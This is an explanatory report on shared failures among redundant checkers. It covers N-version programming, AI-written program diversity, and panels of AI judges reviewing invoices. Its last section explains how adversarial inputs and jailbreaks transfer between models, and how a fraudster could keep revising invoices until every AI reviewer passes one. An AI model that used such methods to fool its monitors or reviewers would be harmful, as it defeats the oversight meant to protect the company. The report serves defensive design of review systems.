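| Error record | Test date, number of labelled cases, joint misses with the checked agent, and who checked the grading |

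Suppliers will leave gaps in the lineage entry unless a contract or law requires them to complete it. The institution should write "unknown" in those gaps and assume an overlap until a test on labelled cases suggests otherwise. A supplier that refuses to name its base model may still confirm in writing that it is not the one the checked agent uses.

The error record applies only to the versions the institution tested. Bhardwaj and colleagues likewise say that upgrading any of the models invalidates the reliability guarantees they calculate. The institution should retest the payment agent and its reviewer together whenever either one changes. The person who keeps the inventory needs to see every department's entries, because the team that buys the payment agent may not know which model the audit team has chosen.

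## Writing the same program several times

Software engineers counted shared errors long before AI models could review invoices. Programs are easier to study than reviewers because a computer can run a program on a million test cases, and each output is either right or wrong.

N-version programming, an idea from 1978, checks a program by comparing several versions of it. Different teams each write a version from the same specification, without talking to one another. All the versions run on the same input, and a small program called a voter passes on the majority's answer. If one of three versions is faulty, the voter still passes on the correct answer from the other two.

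Suppose each of three versions fails on 1 input in 1,000. If their failures are independent, two or more fail on the same input only about 3 times in a million, so a majority vote is more than 300 times as reliable as one version. Another arrangement uses only two versions and stops when they disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples. The Airbus A310's flap controls disconnected if two programs gave clearly different outputs, and a Swedish railway system turned its signals red. Stopping was acceptable because the aircraft could land without the flap controls and the trains could wait.

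### A backup that runs the same software

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), two units measured the rocket's angle and movement, and the second was ready to take over if the first failed. Both had identical hardware and software, so the rocket had a backup unit but no second version of the software.

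The software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine, which served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, converted a number that grew with the rocket's horizontal speed into an integer. Ariane 5 moved sideways faster than Ariane 4, so the number became too large to convert and caused an error in both units. The specification required a unit to shut down after any such error, so both shut down almost simultaneously.

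This was a common-mode failure, in which several components fail together for one shared reason. The Board found that the engineers had designed the backup for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once. The second unit gave no protection against an error in the software both units ran.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

N-version programming would have given the second unit different software, but its value depends on whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson doubted that they do, because people tend to make the same mistakes on a hard problem even when they work apart.

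Knight and Leveson asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, to write the same program without discussing it. The program had to decide from simulated radar readings whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. It checked 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and produced 241 outputs for each input.

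Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that no single set would remove the faults the programs had in common. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on one million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a heavily tested reference program.

Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on software research, gives 127 as the number expected if the programs had failed independently. On 704 of the inputs at least three programs failed, and on two of those eight failed.

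Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities, so using students from different universities did not help. For example, some students tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring the angle they formed. That angle can be 0 or 180 degrees when the points are in line, but more than one student checked for only one of these values. Knight and Leveson estimated that about half of the faults they found involved two or more programs.

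The experiment covered one small task, and most of the students had less than a year of work experience. But the programmer with the most experience of similar systems also made several of the common mistakes. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had originally concluded only that the method might be less reliable than it would be if versions failed independently, and that using more versions might make up the difference. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) report that a later experiment with better training and a stable specification found far fewer shared failures.

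Showing that versions fail independently is much harder than showing that they don't. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical software needs. Checking that two programs fail together only once in a billion runs would take billions of runs. Knight and Leveson's million runs took several hundred hours of computer time per program.

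### Why teams that never meet fail together

In 1985 David Eckhardt and Larry Lee explained how programs written by teams that have no contact can still fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are hard for every team, just as some cases were hard for every judge on the uneven panel. In their model, an input's difficulty is the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team will fail on it.

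Suppose 1 input in 100 is hard and a team's program has a 10% chance of failing on each hard input. The program never fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000 overall, and independence would predict that two programs fail together once in a million inputs. But on a hard input both fail with a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they fail together on 1 input in 10,000. That is a hundred times the prediction, although neither team influenced the other. In general,

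Pr(both fail) = p² + Var(difficulty)

where p is the average failure rate and Var(difficulty) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs. In the example, the two terms are 0.000001 and 0.000099. The variance is never negative, so on average two teams that work in the same way cannot do better than independence. They match it only if every input is equally hard.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller replied in 1989 that the teams need not work in the same way. A project can require them to use different programming languages, algorithms or data structures, and an input that is hard with one method may be easy with another. For methods A and B,

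Pr(both fail) = pA × pB + Cov(difficulty with A, difficulty with B)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard with one method tend to be hard with the other. It can also be negative, and then the two programs fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. In the next table, each method still has its own hard inputs, 1 in 100, and fails on a tenth of them.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard with B | Inputs on which both fail, per million |
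|---|---|
| All | 100 |
| One in five | 20 |
| One in a hundred, the overlap expected by coincidence | 1 |
| None | 0 |

For joint failures to be rarer than independence predicts, the two sets of hard inputs must overlap less than they would by chance, which is hard to achieve. The second row is a more realistic goal. Its joint failures are 20 times what independence predicts, but only a fifth of what two teams using the same method would produce.

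Almeida and colleagues tested the idea on thousands of programs that people submitted to a programming contest site before AI could write code. Pairing a C program with one in C++, a closely related language, usually helped only slightly more than pairing two programs in the same language. Pairing C++ with Java or Pascal helped more.

### The experiment with AI programmers

N-version programming stayed rare partly because three versions cost about three times as much as one. AI has made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (June 2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. They had 23 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, each write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests.

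Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed on the million inputs, compared with 6 of the students' 27. Shape of Code suggests that the gap may be mainly due to how many errors the students made, because human programmers in later studies also made far fewer.

The AI programs still failed together on 429 inputs, while about 115 would be expected if their failures were independent. This comparison understates the correlation because one program failed 10,469 times, and by the same formula its chance overlaps with the others make up about three-quarters of the expected 115. When Ron and colleagues compared only programs in the same language, joint failures were 17 to 155 times the number expected.

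Most of the failures came from two of the 15 conditions. Both depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs in all three languages.

Using a different coding tool, or one from a different developer, did little to prevent such overlaps. Among pairs in which both programs had failed at least once, 65% of those from the same coding tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different tools.

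Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote on each input for all 17,296 possible trios of the 48 programs. A single program failed 387 times on average, and a trio 131 times. The worst program alone adds 218 to the single-program average, but other programs didn't share most of its mistakes, so the other two members of a trio could outvote it. No trio failed more than 419 times.

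Of the trios, 11,844 never failed, but 10,296 of those included at least two programs that never failed on their own, and two perfect programs always outvote the third. The 7,000 trios with at most one perfect program are a better test. Of these, 1,548 (22%) never failed, because their members made errors on different inputs. A user could not simply have picked a perfect program instead, since all 48 had passed the same kind of entry test.

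The experiment covered one specification, with one attempt per combination of model and language. *N-version programming moves the goal posts* (Thomas, 2026), a message sent to a system safety mailing list that month, compares AI models to people who learned in much the same way and so overlook the same things. Thomas hoped for more research before anyone called the technique adequate for safety applications.

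### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

Two studies from July 2026 used more tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 contest problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and formed groups of three or five from the rest. For each group, they calculated how much of the theoretical benefit the vote achieved:

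share of the gain = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of the members) / (reliability expected with independent failures − average reliability of the members)

Reliability, the probability of passing every test for a problem, rose from 0.88 with one program to 0.90 with three and 0.91 with five. If the programs had failed independently, the gain would have been more than twice as large. Part of the shortfall arises because some tests are harder than others, as Eckhardt and Lee described, while the calculation for independent failures treats every test as equally hard.

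| Group | Share of the gain, three versions | Share of the gain, five versions |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 43% | 44% |
| All versions from one model | 27% | 24% |
| All versions in one language | 37% | 37% |
| All versions from one style of instruction | 41% | 42% |

Using more than one model helped most, raising the share of the gain achieved to 44% for groups of both three and five versions. Using several languages helped less, and rewording the instructions made little difference. The choice of models also mattered. Groups drawn from GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 59% of the gain with three versions and 69% with five.

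However, no mixture beat the best single model, much as Kohli found with nine AI judges. The strongest pair reached a reliability of 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. The twelve models did not include the most powerful ones available in 2026.

Nogueira and colleagues also read roughly 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. The problem depended on where values lay in a grid, but most of the programs used only overall quantities, such as the grid's size. Varied failures can therefore have one cause, and a new batch of tests might expose the same weakness in all the programs at once.

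Almeida and colleagues studied pairs of programs in which one correct program is enough, like the invoice reviewers who can each stop a payment. They measured how many times less often a pair fails than one of its programs does alone. If failures are independent, two programs that each fail on 1 input in 10,000 should fail together 10,000 times less often than either one alone.

| Task | Failure rate of one program | Two human programs | Two AI programs | One of each | If independent |
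|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest number sequence ("3n+1") | 1 in 10,000 | 168 times | 3,345 times | 6,342 times | 10,000 times |
| Divisibility of factorials ("Factovisors") | 1 in 100,000 | 212 times | 119 times | 407 times | 100,000 times |

Pairing a human's program with an AI's worked best on both tasks. On the first task, programs by humans and by commercial AI models tended to fail on different inputs. On 3,725 of the 5,000 test inputs, human programs failed about 43% of the time and programs from commercial models only about 2.5%. Some human and AI pairs failed together less often than independent programs would, which Littlewood and Miller had said was possible. On the second task, the best pair was still far from independent.

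Pairs of AI-written programs failed together much less often when the two programs were in different languages. On the first task, C++ and Java programs that each failed on 1 input in 20,000 failed together about 44,000 times less often than either did alone. For pairs drawn from all the AI programs, the ratio was about 4,800 at the same failure rate. Both ratios should be treated with caution because they are based on few remaining faults.

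A pair can also have a high ratio when one of its programs is poor. Pairing human programs with those from weaker models produced a ratio of 2.9 million on the first task. The weaker models' programs failed often, but in scattered places where the human programs rarely failed, so the human programs supplied nearly all the reliability. The pair's failure rate therefore matters as well as the ratio.

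The two studies reach different conclusions about whether to vary the model or the language first. Nogueira and colleagues tested 224 problems, while Almeida and colleagues tested only three and did not separately measure the effect of mixing models. Using different models is therefore the safer first step, and using different languages is an easy addition. A suitable human partner may be harder to find, because the people in Almeida's data worked without AI. A programmer who writes the second version with help from the model that wrote the first may reproduce its mistakes.

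### When the specification is at fault

Ron and colleagues traced most of the shared failures to weaknesses in the specification, but that explanation fits some faults better than others. For example, some programs used the wrong circle when checking whether three points fit inside one. That question has one right answer, so those programs made a mistake in geometry.

Conditions 3 and 10 are more doubtful. They compare an angle with a limit, and a programmer can measure the angle inside the corner or the one outside it. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding makes them give different answers in borderline cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs measured the outside angle and the reference program measured the inside one, so the borderline cases counted as failures.

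Four students in the 1986 experiment had a similar problem when they compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. Knight and Leveson blamed a poor understanding of rounding and believed that none of the shared faults came from their carefully revised specification. Deciding whether the programmer or the specification caused such a fault is partly a matter of judgment.

Improving the specification would not make the models independent. Nogueira's problems had precise specifications and one correct result each, and the models still failed together. But an ambiguous or incomplete specification can also cause shared failures, and no mix of models removes that cause because every model works from the same document. The voter at least detects a disagreement when the models interpret an unclear rule differently, but it accepts the result when they all choose the same wrong interpretation.

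For example, the partners in the Ariane 5 project agreed to leave the trajectory out of the specification for the rocket's measuring units. A second team working from that document might have protected the conversion anyway, but it would have had no reason to expect such large numbers. If its version had hit any similar error, the specification would still have required the unit to shut down.

*Galápagos* (Ron, Gaspar and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that uses an AI model to write variants of a finished program. Separate software keeps only the variants it can prove equivalent to the original. The variants protect against faults in the compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for the machine, because a compiler is unlikely to mistranslate all of them. They don't protect against mistakes in the original program, which appear in every variant.

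One remedy is to write the specification twice. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project whose team produced two independent specifications in a formal language and compared them mathematically before anyone wrote a program, which allowed the team to find and repair errors in them. Another project used three specifications in three languages, but one person wrote them all, so a single misunderstanding could have appeared in all three.

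A company that gives two AI reviewers differently worded copies of one checklist is repeating the second project. If the checklist requires extra approval for invoices above $10,000 but does not mention tax, both reviewers may leave tax out of the total. The company could instead ask two people who know the payment policy to write checklists independently, then compare the results on awkward invoices before giving the checklists to the reviewers.

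## Combining the verdicts of several models

A company with several AI reviewers must choose how many to use, how to combine their verdicts into one decision, whether they see each other's answers, and who decides when they disagree. Most experiments on these choices used simple classification tasks, and many of the models tested are no longer the strongest available.

### How many judges to use

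The nine judges that Kohli tested came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The main dataset had 1,000 such pairs. For each pair, 100 people had already given an answer, and Kohli counted the most common one as correct.

All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which is why the panel was worth only the 2.18 effective votes reported earlier. Panels of three judges were worth 1.69 effective votes on average and panels of five were worth 1.96, so going from five judges to nine added only 0.22.

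Using judges from several developers made little difference. Two judges from the same developer had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for judges from different developers, and the most closely correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Rewording the instructions didn't help either. When Kohli told the judges to reason step by step, the effective number of votes fell to 1.94 and the panel's accuracy dropped from 72.0% to 69.2%.

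People seemed to err more independently. Kohli drew ten human answers for each pair and calculated 5.79 effective votes on the main dataset, and 4.78 and 4.03 on two others. This comparison favours people because their own majority defines the correct answer, so a mistake that most of them share is never counted. Kohli also treated the people in the pool as interchangeable, so the calculation can't show whether particular people tend to make the same mistakes.

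A larger panel gave better results in *SynthAVE*, a study from Amazon (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026). Each judge read a product description and a claim about the product, such as "colour: silver", and decided whether the description supported the claim, contradicted it or left it open. The 21 judges were seven models, each run with three different sets of instructions. Their average error correlation was 0.36, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. Even so, the majority was right on 95.2% of 12,726 products, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge.

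With only three judges, three models following the same instructions averaged 91.8%, while one model following three different sets of instructions averaged 89.9%. A company that uses three judges should therefore use three different models.

The gains from going beyond that are less certain, because the panel helped decide which answers counted as correct. The software that wrote the product descriptions also recorded an intended answer for each one. When the panel's majority matched that answer, as it did for 88.9% of the products, the team accepted it without review. An expert decided the other 1,416 cases.

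The expert later checked 400 of the accepted answers and found 12 wrong, from which Scarinci and colleagues estimate that about 2.4% of all the accepted answers are wrong. The scoring counts each wrong answer as a success for the panel and a mistake for any judge that correctly disagreed. The panel's lead of 3.1 percentage points would disappear if its best judge had correctly rejected roughly three-quarters of these wrong answers, so the lead is probably real but smaller than it looks. The scoring also favours larger panels, because 18 judges resemble the full panel more than three do.

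### Majority, weighted vote or best judge

Kohli compared the majority's accuracy with that of the best single judge and with an estimate for nine independent judges of the same skill.

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Estimate for independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, main dataset | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second dataset | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
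| Choosing the likelier of two explanations | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The estimate for the main dataset allows for some pairs being harder than others. Kohli sorted the pairs into three groups by how much people had disagreed about them, and difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap between 72% and 94%. Sorting them into ten groups raised the share to 13.5%. This measure of difficulty comes from people, so it avoids the problem Jo and colleagues described, in which a blind spot shared by all the models looks like a hard question.

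Weighting the votes recovered little of the gap. Kohli gave more accurate judges more weight, which raised the panel's accuracy on the main dataset from 72.0% to 72.2%. The Dawid-Skene method, which estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement without knowing the right answers, lowered accuracy to 70.7%. This method is prone to error when judges share mistakes, because a judge that repeats a common mistake looks reliable. Its best result was on the task with two explanations, where it closed 10.5% of the gap.

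A third method gave less weight to judges whose errors overlapped. It closed 20.6% of the gap when judges compared AI answers, but did worse than a plain majority vote on the explanations task. Kohli left it out of the headline finding that stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap. A company could still try it if it tests the weights on cases it didn't use to set them.

Relying on the best judge also takes labelled cases, because the best judge on one task may not be the best on another. Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, was the most accurate on the main dataset, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most accurate on the second dataset and at comparing AI answers. Kohli also chose the best judge using the same answers that scored it, which makes its accuracy look slightly higher than it would be on new cases.

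An equal vote gives the best and worst judges the same weight, even though their accuracy can differ greatly. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without internet access. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 90.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and the weakest model answered 57.7% correctly.

The models ranked in nearly the same order on the multiple-choice questions as on written answers, with a rank correlation of 0.94. A cheap multiple-choice test can therefore help a buyer find the strongest candidates, but it doesn't show how reliable they are. On written answers, no model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness.

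### When voting helps

A panel's vote is usually more accurate than its average judge. On Kohli's main dataset, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time and the majority 72.0%. At Amazon, the average judge scored 88.0% and the full panel 95.2%. The best judge was about four points above the average in both cases, so the panel was more accurate than its best member by about three points at Amazon but only slightly on Kohli's dataset.

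Error correlation can't explain the difference, because it was almost the same in the two panels. The majority verdict depends on how many judges are wrong on the same case. If four of nine judges make the same mistake, the other five outvote them, but if a fifth judge also makes it, the majority is wrong. This often happened with Kohli's judges. They called too many pairs contradictions, which accounted for about half of the cases that all nine got wrong. Testing the judges separately on each type of case would reveal this tendency.

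A company can also remove each judge in turn and recount the vote. When Kohli did this, accuracy rose in six cases out of nine. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro helped most, adding 1.3 points, although Gemini was about as accurate as the average member. Its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, so the three often voted together.

Combining several runs of one model can produce a small gain. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government*, Liu, Wang and Shi (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to decide from audio whether each speaker at a city council meeting was an official or a member of the public. One run compared the speaker with labelled clips from a fixed collection, another with neighbouring speakers from the same meeting, and a third was given audio of the speakers immediately before and after.

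Three runs of the same model were right on 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of 1,761 speakers, and their majority vote was right on 87.7%. The one-point lead over the best run could be due to chance (p = 0.097). The runs were not fully independent, because the third also received labels that the second had produced. Between 24% and 30% of each run's errors were made by that run alone. A majority vote can correct those errors, but not the ones the model makes however the question is presented.

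Liu and colleagues also tried other rules. Labeling a speaker as public if either of two runs did so identified 85% of the public speakers, and 80% of the "public" labels were correct. Requiring both runs to agree identified 70%, with 92% of the labels correct. A majority vote of three runs identified 78%, with 90% correct. The first rule would suit a payment check where missing fraud is the main concern, even if the reviewers share a model.

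### Letting the judges confer

Some designers have AI judges debate. The models answer separately, read each other's answers and then answer again, often for several rounds. Estornell and Liu (2024) showed mathematically in *Multi-LLM Debate* that when the models are similar, or give similar answers, the debate tends to settle on the majority's initial answer. If that answer is a misconception that the models all learned from common training data, the debate will probably settle on it too.

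A debate like this can hide useful information about which cases divided the judges. Suppose three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, and after discussion they all adopt the initial majority's answer. The group is right in 78.4% of cases, the same as in a plain vote. But all three judges are wrong in 21.6% of cases after the discussion, compared with 2.7% before it.

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) summarises a study by Gu and colleagues of six multi-agent systems and 3,600 medical cases. The agents suppressed a correct minority view in 24% to 38% of cases, depending on the dataset. They sometimes agreed confidently on a wrong answer because they all had the same weakness, and evidence that one agent raised early on could be missing from the final decision.

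Discussion may not have caused all of that, because a vote overrules minorities too. Kohli's judges never saw each other's answers, yet in about 229 of the 1,000 pairs at least one judge was right and the majority's verdict was wrong. To measure the harm from discussion alone, a researcher would have to compare the answers given after discussion with a vote on the answers given before it.

Seck's remedy is a separate step that checks whether a challenge found a real weakness in the reasoning or only pressured the agent to give way. Serious cases then need a person's approval. His system correctly decided 10 of 11 appeals against insurers' refusals, compared with six and five for two standard agent designs. He built the system and wrote the test, and 11 cases are too few to show which part of the system helped.

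Discussion is more promising when each judge has seen something the others haven't. If one invoice reviewer notices that the account number differs from last month's, it can send the others both records to check. A company that lets its judges discuss cases should save each judge's first verdict and use those verdicts to decide which cases a person should review. That person should receive the original documents as well as the agents' summary of them.

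### Sending disagreements to a person

When its AI judges disagree, a company can send the case to a person, much as screening clinics send disagreements between two radiologists to a third. Kohli's published results show how this might work. In the table below, the figures for a person who is always right are an upper limit, and the last column assumes a person who is right on 80% of the cases they receive.

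| Rule for the 1,000 pairs | Pairs the person reviews | Correct, if the person is always right | Correct, if the person is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge decides | 0 | 718 | 718 |
| Majority of nine decides | 0 | 720 | 720 |
| Person decides if two or more judges dissent | 503 | 933 | 832 |
| Person decides if any judge dissents | 681 | 971 | 835 |

Asking a person to decide helped much more than any way of weighting the votes, but it required a lot of reviewing because the judges disagreed on two-thirds of the pairs. The last two rows also show that reviewing more pairs can add little. When only one judge dissented, the majority was already right 78.7% of the time, so a person who is right 80% of the time would review 178 more pairs to get two or three more right. A case is worth sending to a person only if that person is more reliable than the panel on cases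 with the same split.

Amazon's judges disagreed less, so review would take less work there. For 1,370 products, about a tenth of the total, no more than 70% of the judges agreed on an answer. About half of the panel's known errors were on these products.

Passing the hard cases to a bigger model may not work. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) used results from 53 students in a graduate computer science course, who had each asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models difficult science and mathematics questions, repeating every question 50 times. Ding simulated starting with the smallest model and moving up when its answers disagreed too often. This gave 30% to 36% correct answers, compared with 40% when the middle-sized model answered everything. The largest model was no more accurate than the middle one on these questions, so there was little reason to send it the hard ones.

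Agreement was more useful for saving money. Ding calculated that stopping once a model's repeated answers reached a consensus would have used 60% fewer answers, with the same error rate.

### Giving judges different evidence

A panel of models can't make up for information missing from the one document they all read. In one of Amazon's cases, the description of a wall clock didn't mention an alarm, and the panel accepted the claim that the clock had none. The panel should have answered that the description didn't give enough information. More judges reading the same description might have made the same assumption, but the manufacturer's data sheet would have shown whether the clock had an alarm.

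Judges that use different evidence can also fail in different circumstances. Liu and colleagues tested their audio method on 593 speakers against a method that had Gemini read a transcript of the speech. On the noisiest quarter of the recordings, the audio method was right 82.0% of the time, compared with 73.3% for the text method. On the clearest quarter, the text method was slightly better, at 84.7% to 83.3%. A panel could use both and give the audio method more weight when the recording is poor, although the team did not test this.

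Evidence that is different but much weaker may add little. A version that used only video was right 75.7% of the time, and about a fifth of the speakers were off camera. For an invoice, the delivery record or a call to the supplier would be a stronger second source.

### Spot checks on unanimous verdicts

A rule that sends only disagreements to a person will never reveal an error that all the judges share. Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Some of the 29 verdicts may be defensible, because the people who labelled the pairs also disagreed about many of them.

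A model's agreement with itself can be just as misleading as agreement between models. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the largest GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of Ding's results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Part of the agreement came from the order of the options, because the models avoided the last option whatever it contained.

Ding then compared GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's models on 46 of the questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer on 10 of 14 questions (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 10 of 15, also well above chance, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, which could be a coincidence. The samples are small, and a few of the answer keys may be wrong.

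Unanimity was a much better sign of a correct verdict at Amazon. The expert and a second reviewer found no errors in 100 unanimous verdicts. Those verdicts had already passed another check, because they matched the software's intended answer. With no errors in 100 checks, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 checks without an error, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

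Fraud is harder to find this way because it is rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 invoices, three reviewers with correlated errors all passed about 4 of the 100 false ones, along with roughly 8,900 honest ones. Someone checking approved invoices at random would have to examine about 2,200 to expect to find a false one.

The company should therefore mix known false invoices into the normal flow and count how many pass every reviewer, which measures the joint miss rate directly. Staff can plant only the kinds of fraud they have thought of, so a person should also check a random sample of real approvals, weighted toward large payments and new suppliers. That person should look at bank and delivery records before seeing the panel's verdict, and should not use any model from the panel to do the checking.

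## Testing a panel with inputs made to mislead it

The measurements so far come from cases that nobody designed to mislead the reviewers. A fraudster can keep changing a false invoice until every reviewer passes it, so the correlation between reviewers' errors on ordinary cases understates the danger from an opponent.

The two reviewers each miss 10% of false invoices, and their misses have a correlation of 0.4, so 4.6% get past both. If a fraudster keeps submitting new drafts, each with a 4.6% chance of passing, 49 drafts give a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. With independent reviewers, each draft would have a 1% chance and the fraudster would need about 230. Independence makes the search nearly five times as long but doesn't stop it. Real searches are probably shorter, because the fraudster learns from each rejection. The company might notice 49 rejected invoices, but anyone who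 guesses which commercial models it uses can rent them and test drafts without the company seeing.

In the common-shock model, a shared cause makes all the reviewers miss the same small share of cases. An opponent who discovers that cause can put it in every invoice.

### From altered pictures to a panel of twelve networks

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make a model give the wrong answer. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) gives the example of a panda photograph that a model no longer recognises as a panda after changes too small for a person to see. A transferable adversarial input also misleads other models.

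In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that images altered to mislead one network that reads handwritten digits often mislead others. They split 60,000 training images into halves, trained two networks of different sizes on one half and a third network on the other, and altered test images to mislead one network at a time. At a fixed strength, the altered images misled the other network trained on the same half 96% to 98% of the time. When the networks were trained on different halves, the rate was 22% to 50%. Random noise of the same strength caused errors on fewer than 3% of the images. A company that tests its reviewers only with smudged scans is running the equivalent of the noise test, and could miss inputs that would mislead several reviewers at once.

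The next year, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained twelve networks of one design, each from a different random start, and combined their predictions. The panel misclassified 91.1% of images altered to mislead all twelve networks and 87.9% of images altered to mislead only one, so an opponent who knew one member did almost as well as one who knew them all. When two networks of different designs were both wrong about an altered image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, so a rule that sends disagreements to a person would have missed most of those errors.

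The twelve networks had the same design and training data, so they represent a mixed panel poorly. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 image models. With one type of alteration, transfer was close to 100% between larger and smaller models of the same design, but often much lower between designs. Images that misled VGG 16 usually misled Inception-v2 as well, but the reverse was much less common.

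### Why separately trained models fall for the same input

Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that models trained for the same task learn similar rules, so a change that pushes one model towards a wrong answer pushes the others the same way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that a model uses any pattern in its training images that helps to predict the answer, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Some of these patterns work well on ordinary images, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. Two models trained on similar images will probably learn many of the same fragile patterns.

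To test this, the team slightly altered each photograph in a standard ten-class collection so that a model put it in the wrong class, then labelled it with that wrong class. To a person, every picture looked unchanged and every label looked like a mistake. A new model trained only on these pictures was still right on 63.3% of ordinary photographs when the team had picked the wrong classes at random, and on 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label. A model trained on the original collection was right on 95.3%. The 43.7% is the stronger evidence because the visible content of those pictures pointed to the wrong answers, so the model could only have learned anything useful from the faint alterations.

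Ilyas and colleagues also trained five network designs on the relabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from the pictures were also misled most often by transferred images. Five designs is a small sample, and the team does not claim that fragile cues are the only cause. They cite a researcher who built adversarial images that did not transfer. A model trained on those images learned little, which fits their explanation.

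The models share these cues because using them improves accuracy. Two highly accurate models trained on similar data could therefore have the same weakness even if their developers were never in contact.

### Transfer between language models

Most research on inputs made to mislead language models uses jailbreaks, which get a model to break its developer's rules. Their success rates show how weaknesses carry over from one model to another, but they don't measure how often a panel would approve a false invoice.

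Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested more than 10,000 such inputs on 20 open models from three families. They also measured how similarly each pair of models represented ordinary requests internally. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer of jailbreaks, but some dissimilar pairs also shared weaknesses, so low similarity doesn't rule them out. When the team trained one model on another's answers to harmless requests, jailbreaks transferred between the two more often. This gives a company another reason to ask which models' outputs a supplier used in training.

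*AnchorRep* (2026) reports that inputs made for Mistral worked on NeuralChat, a model from the same family, 72% of the time, but only 25% of the time in the other direction. Within families, the rank correlation between internal similarity and transfer was 0.91. That figure probably overstates the relationship, because the researchers left out three models and assigned two others to a family based on similarity rather than lineage.

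Transfer between models has also largely failed. In 2024, two teams altered images to jailbreak models that accept both pictures and text, but the images worked only on the models they were made for. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, attribute the failure to where the attack acts. All models read the same words, but each represents them internally in its own way. In the models studied, a small added component translates a picture into that internal representation, so altering the picture is closer to altering one model's representation than to changing a text that every model reads.

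They proved the principle for two networks that give identical answers to every input but use different internal representations. Any input that misleads one also misleads the other. If the representations are related at random, a change made directly to one network's representation has only an even chance of pushing the other network the same way, and usually has little effect on it. In experiments, changes to one language model's internal representations rarely worked on another. Text made to mislead two models succeeded on 14 others at rates from 0 to 100%, apparently more often when the models were built on the same language model.

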